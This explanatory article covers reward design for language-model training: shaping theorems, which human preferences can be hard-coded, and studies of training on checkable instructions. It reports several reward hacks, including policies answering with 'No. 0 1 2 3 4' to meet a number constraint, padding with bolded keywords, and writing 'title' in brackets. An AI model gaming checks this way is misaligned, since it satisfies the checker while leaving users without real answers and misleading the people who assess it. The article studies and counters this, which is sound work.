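where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count and is often 1 for language models. The literature calls $\Phi$ a potential function, which has nothing to do with the potentials that describe atoms. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the idea with cycles. When $\gamma$ is 1, a learner that returns to its starting state has gained nothing, because all the changes in $\Phi$ cancel. The bicycle would lose as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding toward it.

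The same cancellation happens over a whole response, where the added rewards sum to the value of $\Phi$ at the end minus its value at the start. All responses to a prompt start from the same state, and the theorem requires every finished response to be treated as the same final state, with $\Phi$ equal to zero. The total added reward is therefore the same for every response to a prompt, so their ranking by reward does not change. This constant also drops out of $\exp(r/\beta)$ after normalisation, so the best policy under a KL term stays the same.

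A length penalty does not have this form. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 points per token. A response of 400 tokens loses 0.4 and a response of 100 tokens loses 0.1, which gives the shorter one an advantage of 0.3. A developer could try to write the penalty as a change in $\Phi$ by setting $\Phi$ to −0.001 times the number of tokens so far. But the theorem requires $\Phi$ to return to zero at the end, so the last step would add back everything subtracted earlier, and the total penalty would be zero for both responses.

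Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless developers know more about that task. A length penalty, a format check or a written rule may be harmless for a particular set of prompts, but no general theorem guarantees it.

The theorem assumes that the original reward is correct but hard to learn from. Developers add a length penalty because they think the learned reward is wrong and want a different policy to score highest. An added reward that satisfied the theorem would leave the incentive for a reward hack unchanged, so a term that can stop the hack must also be able to make a good response score below a worse one.

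## Which human preferences are narrow enough to hard-code

A fixed term can also penalise good responses, so developers have to choose carefully which properties to write into a reward. Short-range repulsion is a useful guide because the same formula works in every material. Its reliability depends on five features, and each suggests a test for a proposed reward term.

1. The program measures the property itself. The repulsion depends on the distance between two nuclei, and a simulation program calculates exactly that distance. A program that counts the word "please" measures only a sign of politeness, which a rude reply can also contain.
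2. The desired direction is the same in every context. At short range, pushing two atoms closer together always raises the energy. Extra words improve one answer and spoil another.
3. The program can tell when the term applies. One distance identifies a pair of atoms that is too close. No such number identifies a harmful request.
4. Where the term applies, it should outweigh everything else. Nothing about the rest of a crystal makes up for two lithium nuclei 0.15 Å apart. A reader may gladly accept a good recipe that breaks a rule about its format.
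5. Elsewhere the term has no effect. The repulsion is zero at ordinary bond lengths and leaves those to the learned potential. A charge for every token affects every response.

When a preference fails a test for hard-coding, the reason it fails often suggests an alternative. If code cannot measure the property or recognise the situation where it applies, a judge model sometimes can. If people want more of the property in some contexts and less in others, developers should leave the preference to a reward model. If people would trade the property against others, a small weight is safer than a pass/fail gate.

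### Ten properties

| Property | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hard token limit | hard-code | The count is exact, and a response that the system cuts off may never reach its answer. |
| Valid JSON | hard-code where another program reads the output | A parser gives an exact verdict, and the receiving program can't use anything else. |
| Requested language | hard-code with a classifier | Languages are easy to tell apart, but names, quotations and code need exceptions. |
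| Exact numerical answer | hard-code after testing the checker | Only one value is right, but the checker may reject it in unusual notation. |
| Banned string | hard-code if the string has no legitimate use | A search is exact, but most words are acceptable in some context. |
| Brevity | leave to the reward model | The count is exact, but the best length depends on the question and the reader. |
| Politeness | leave to a judge or reward model | Code can count polite phrases but cannot recognise a sneer. |
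| Refusing harmful requests | written rules and a judge | Refusal should outweigh helpfulness here, but code cannot recognise harm. |
| Avoiding flattery | leave to a judge or reward model | Praise is flattery only if the work does not deserve it. |
| Honesty | hard-code a few checkable claims, leave the rest | Most of it depends on facts and intentions that no program can look up. |

Whether a ban on a string is narrow enough to hard-code depends on the string. No response should contain a user's password, so a penalty for including it can safely outweigh all other reward terms. But a historian may need to quote a slur, and a ban on the word would penalise the quotation as heavily as an insult.

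Refusing harmful requests takes priority over other preferences, because a helpful tone does not make up for instructions that get someone killed. But a hand-written rule cannot reliably recognize these requests. A filter for the word "kill" would also flag a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process, and the policy would learn to refuse harmless requests.

A program can check parts of honesty, such as whether a quotation appears in the document a response cites. But a response can mislead with accurate quotations, so this check covers only one form of dishonesty. The conclusions about politeness, flattery and honesty rest more on argument than on experiment, whereas Mu and colleagues tested written rules for refusals directly.

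Some developers already apply a version of the first test. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to write a checking program only if it is certain that the program will verify a requirement exactly, and to return "NONE" otherwise. The prompt restricts code to syntax and format, and advises against it when an answer can be written in many ways.

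### Preferences about many responses

Some preferences concern how often something happens. One counselling reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, but one of Baldo and colleagues' policies opened most of its replies that way. A program that scores one reply at a time has to penalise every "Okay" or none. To control the frequency, a program has to count the "Okay" openings in a batch of replies to different prompts and penalise them only above a chosen share.

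Flattery is also easier to measure by comparing several responses than by judging one alone. Developers could submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the policy praises the essay more when it is presented as the user's, the difference cannot come from the essay's quality.

A check on single responses can also miss a loss of variety. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained models with programs that check writing instructions, then tested them on mathematics. They sampled up to 32 solutions per problem and counted the problems with at least one correct solution. This count fell during training at every number of samples from 4 to 32. Over the same period, the models began more of their responses with an answer instead of a step-by-step derivation. When the researchers controlled the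 opening themselves, the chance of finding a correct solution changed, so the opening was at least part of the cause.

Training on mathematics had a different effect on writing instructions. For one model, the average success rate on a standard test rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. Both can happen if the policy becomes more consistent. Suppose it succeeds half the time on each of two prompts. With 32 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training makes it always succeed on one and always fail on the other, the average is still 50 per cent, but it solves only one prompt.

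This matters for later training because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when every response receives the same reward. Wei and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so the exact figures may depend on chance. The pattern is more convincing because the number of prompts with any success fell in two model families and on two tests of writing instructions.

### How programs check writing instructions

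Checkable writing instructions are the best evidence on hard-coded preferences, because researchers have trained policies on them directly and measured what else changed. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test, IFEval. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, such as writing 450 to 500 words, using no commas, giving a set number of bullet points or ending with an exact phrase. A short program checks each type. The test leaves out instructions such as writing in a funny tone, because the standard for a funny tone is unclear.

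The IFEval paper acknowledges that very few instructions are completely verifiable, even among those it uses. If a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text then make an exact comparison fail. IFEval therefore reports a strict score and a loose one. The loose check tries the original response and seven variants, made by removing asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and accepts the response if any version passes.

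The loose check introduces its own errors. A 405-word response breaks a 400-word limit, but it passes if the program removes the opening line "Sure, here is the essay you asked for". The difference was small in practice, with GPT-4 following every instruction in 76.9 per cent of prompts by the strict check and 79.3 per cent by the loose one.

IFEval's programs also don't have to determine which rules apply to a prompt. Zhou and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, attached the right check to each prompt, and removed combinations that made no sense, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. Real users' requests come without checks attached. *AGENTIF* (2025), which examines about 100 instructions from real applications of AI agents, distinguishes constraints that apply only under some condition. Before a program can enforce one of these, something has to determine whether the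 condition holds.

Many real constraints cannot be checked by code. *Harness-IF* (2026) labels each of its 642 constraints for coding agents as checkable by code, by a judge with a written rule, or only by people, and it excludes the last kind from scoring. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), 104 of 234 firm constraints on model-written proposals, or 44 per cent, contain a number that a program can test.

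A program that checks numbers can miss violations of a numerical limit. When the program and a judge model checked the same numerical constraints, the program found violations in 0.5 per cent of cases, while the judge marked 3.9 per cent as stretched or violated. The judge may have been wrong, but a proposal can also state a permitted number and still strain the limit in practice. For example, the program would accept a stated budget of £10,000 under a £10,000 cap even if the plan would obviously cost twice as much.

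### Training on checkable instructions

A policy could do well on IFEval by learning its 25 types of instruction without getting better at following instructions in general. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench to test for this, using 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint, such as writing every $N$th word in French, mentioning at least $N$ different people or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

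Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, was trained with GRPO, using a reward that came only from programs that checked its responses. The training prompts combined several constraints, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 others that do not appear in IFBench. The last column gives the score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the general quality of responses.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
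|---|---|---|---|
| before training on constraints | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| checking programs alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| checking programs and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The skill transferred to IFBench's constraints, which the policy had never trained on, and its score rose by 19 points. The largest gain was on constraints about individual words, from 7.0 to 48.1 per cent. But the policy still failed more than half of the test, and transfer could be limited even within one type of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues found that a policy trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a policy trained on that range.

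*MDP-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar limit. Training with checking programs raised scores on format, punctuation and length constraints close to perfect, but helped much less with language constraints. A reward can make a policy use a skill more reliably, but it is a poor way to teach a skill the policy lacks, such as writing in French.

Training lowered the policy's score on school mathematics only slightly, from 84.3 to 83.2, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12 points, more than a third of its starting value. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to performance on other tests as slight, which fits the mathematics result but not the AlpacaEval 2 result. In one example, the policy was asked how a flower shop should price its plants to maximise profit, in at least 972 words and using several keywords. It kept repeating the keywords in bold without discussing the flower shop.

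The programs measured these constraints correctly, but most of the constraints fail the test of priority. Someone who asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice would probably forgive a second "the", but would have no use for a list of unique words. Valid JSON passes the test when another program has to read the output, because even an excellent answer is useless if the program cannot read it.

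To soften the effect, Pyatkin and colleagues also used a reward model's score. A response that meets a constraint worth 1 point gets 2 points if its score is above a threshold and 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the general quality but lost about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Adding the reward model may have removed some genuine skill along with the hacking, as well as gains that depended on ignoring the request.

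### What the checks leave out

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in current models. Three language models judged how well responses to IFBench prompts answered the underlying request. One prompt required exactly five numbers in the response. Without that constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10. With the constraint, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check and scored 2.00. Among the leading models tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

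They then trained five configurations of small models with checking programs alone. The share of constraints met on IFBench rose from 27.0 to 44.9 per cent on average, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraint before training, and by 2.05 points on prompts where it met the constraint only after training.

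Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a constraint can rule out the best answer. For example, a summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet will read badly. But this does not easily explain why quality also fell on prompts where the model already met the constraint. On those prompts, the model replaced an acceptable response with a worse one that earned the same reward.

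### A reward that omits part of what people want

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain why a reward can be correct about everything it includes and still lead to a bad result. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. A shared budget limits the total, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The reward depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes, and an optimiser raises it as far as the budget allows.

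Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue ($s_A$), quality of engagement ($s_B$), diversity of content ($s_C$) and the well-being of the community ($s_D$). The total value and the budget are

$$U = s_A+s_B+s_C+s_D, \qquad s_A^2+s_B^2+s_C^2+s_D^2 \le 100$$

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. The developers reward only revenue and engagement, which are the easiest to measure. The total can rise at first, reaching its maximum of 20 if the optimiser moves some of the budget from diversity and well-being until all four attributes are at 5. But the reward is then only 10, and the optimiser can still raise it. It finishes with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

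Adding correct terms to the reward improves the end result in this example:

| Attributes in the reward | Total value at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 |

Even when the reward includes three of the four attributes, people end up worse off than at the start, when the total was 18. The loss here is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising an incomplete reward eventually makes the total arbitrarily low. Their main condition is that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less value per unit of budget as it increases.

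Even careful designers can leave things out of a reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward to a commercial contract, which can rarely cover every eventuality because doing so would be impossible or too expensive.

### What this means for adding a few terms

The theorem does not show that adding a fixed term to a reward model does harm. It assumes that the reward completely ignores some attributes, but a reward model trained on human comparisons responds, however imperfectly, to most of what annotators notice. It also assumes that optimisation runs to completion, whereas developers stop training early or penalise distance from the starting policy. Finally, it assumes that more of a rewarded attribute always increases the reward, but a term for valid JSON adds nothing further once the JSON is valid.

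A reward made only of checking programs comes much closer to the theorem's conditions, because it gives no weight to whether the response answers the question. Yoon and colleagues' results look much like what the theorem predicts. The largest gains were on constraints about individual words, which leave the least freedom to write a normal answer, and these constraints also brought the largest loss of quality. The equivalent in materials simulation would be to use the ZBL repulsion as the whole potential, which would keep atoms from overlapping but provide no attraction to bond them.

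One response to this problem is to limit the amount of optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among several studies of that approach. Yoon and colleagues tested it by increasing the KL penalty on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A strong enough penalty kept quality at its starting level of 3.98, but it did so by preventing nearly all of the learning. The share of constraints met rose only from 22.2 to 23.0 per cent.

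Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their current level while the optimiser improves the rest. The other is to let people revise the reward as conditions change, which Dynalize does when it adds penalties during training. They also prove that, under further assumptions, combining the remedies reaches the best possible state. At each step, people reward only the two attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, and everything else stays fixed. In practice, nobody can list every attribute of a good answer or hold all but two of them constant.

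Adding a reward term for something that merely leads to a good result carries a separate risk, which is that the policy may keep collecting that reward instead of pursuing the result. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal and collect a small reward at every time step, or move on to the final goal, which gives a single reward 20 times as large but is followed by a long wait. The agent moves on if the intermediate goal earns nothing, but with even that small reward it does better on average by staying. The example is artificial, but it is a reason to reward a useful step at most once per response. A reward for each "let me check that" would encourage a policy to keep checking and never answer.

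### Rough terms that only block disasters

Five tests may seem too demanding for a reward term meant only to prevent disasters. Such a term could be as crude as the outer part of the ZBL repulsion if it penalised only responses that nobody wants.

A hard-coded penalty is right for failures that a program can recognise, such as an empty response or one that repeats a phrase a hundred times. For other failures, even a small error rate can be harmful. Suppose one response in 10,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 99 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of acceptable responses. It then flags about 100 acceptable responses for every dangerous one it catches. The harm depends on whether the policy can easily express the same content in another way. It can usually avoid a banned phrase with a small change of wording, but it cannot answer a doctor's question about a lethal dose without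 discussing the dose.

A policy may also replace one failure with another. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets. A policy can pass the check by writing the word "title" inside the brackets. The paper collects four such tricks, including dummy lists and repeated letters, and tests policies on prompts designed to provoke them. Adding a judge that assesses whether the response fulfils the user's intention reduced the rate of these tricks from 14.5 to 7.6 per cent. The test prompts were not used in the reward, so the policy had no incentive to learn to evade them. But the measurement covers only tricks that were already known.

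Yoon and colleagues give the best evidence that a rough term can work, and that it may need limits on both sides. They wanted to keep responses relevant without a judge, so they used the starting model to calculate how probable each response would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability per token and $v$ the share of constraints that the response meets. Before training, they also generated one response to the request with the constraint and one without it, and calculated the same quantity for each, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. When $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, the reward is

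$$R = \begin{cases} v, & \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 \ \text{ if } v>0, & \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0, & \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

and a response in the middle range that meets no constraint gets nothing. The lower limit withholds the bonus from responses that have little to do with the request. The upper limit removes the whole reward from responses that are suspiciously predictable. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

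| Reward | Constraints met | Quality (1–10) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| checking programs alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| bonus that always rises with probability | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| bonus with upper limit only | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| bonus with lower limit only | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| bonus with both limits | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

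When the bonus always rose with probability, the policy wrote long, repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. With only an upper limit, it wrote very short responses that did little beyond satisfying the checks. With both limits, the answers kept their quality, but the policy gained only 6.6 points on constraints instead of 19.2.

The limits did not have to be accurate. Each came from a single random response, and when Yoon and colleagues estimated them from eight responses instead, the results hardly changed, which supports using rough terms. But the bonus depends on probabilities from a language model, so it is not purely programmatic, as the repulsion formula is. The policy could also cheat in two directions, whereas the repulsion formula only has to keep atoms from getting too close together.

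### Better data and better reward models

Developers may eventually not need fixed terms if their learned functions become good enough. Meta's UMA potentials suggest this for the repulsion between pairs of atoms, and a better reward model could likewise learn to give no credit for padding.

No program can measure tact or honesty in general, so progress on most human preferences has to come from better judges, comparisons and reward models. The case for relying on learned rewards is weaker for exact properties, such as word count. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that leading reward models had particular trouble with precise instructions, mathematics and factual accuracy. Newer models may do better, but a model that learns to count words can at best match a program that counts them, and the program uses far less compute.

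Researchers use checking scripts to test judge models. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which measures how well these models assess whether responses follow instructions, takes its labels from such scripts where the original benchmarks provide them.

*VerIF* (2025) shows how the two kinds of check complement each other. Its reward uses code for constraints such as length and a judge model for constraints such as style. The researchers trained policies with one part missing and tested them on IFEval and on CFBench, another test of constraints:

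| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| code and judge | 84.5 | 72 |
| without code (two versions) | 76.2 and 81.7 | 73 and 70 |
| without judge | 74.7 | 59 |

Removing the code lowered the score on IFEval but made little difference on CFBench. Removing the judge lowered both scores by more. The judge therefore contributed more, but it did not fully replace the code.

A better reward model is most likely to replace the fixed terms that correct its mistakes, such as penalties for padding or stock phrases. A JSON parser tests whether another program can read the output, so developers will still need it even when the reward model is excellent, just as they still run a compiler on code an expert has written.
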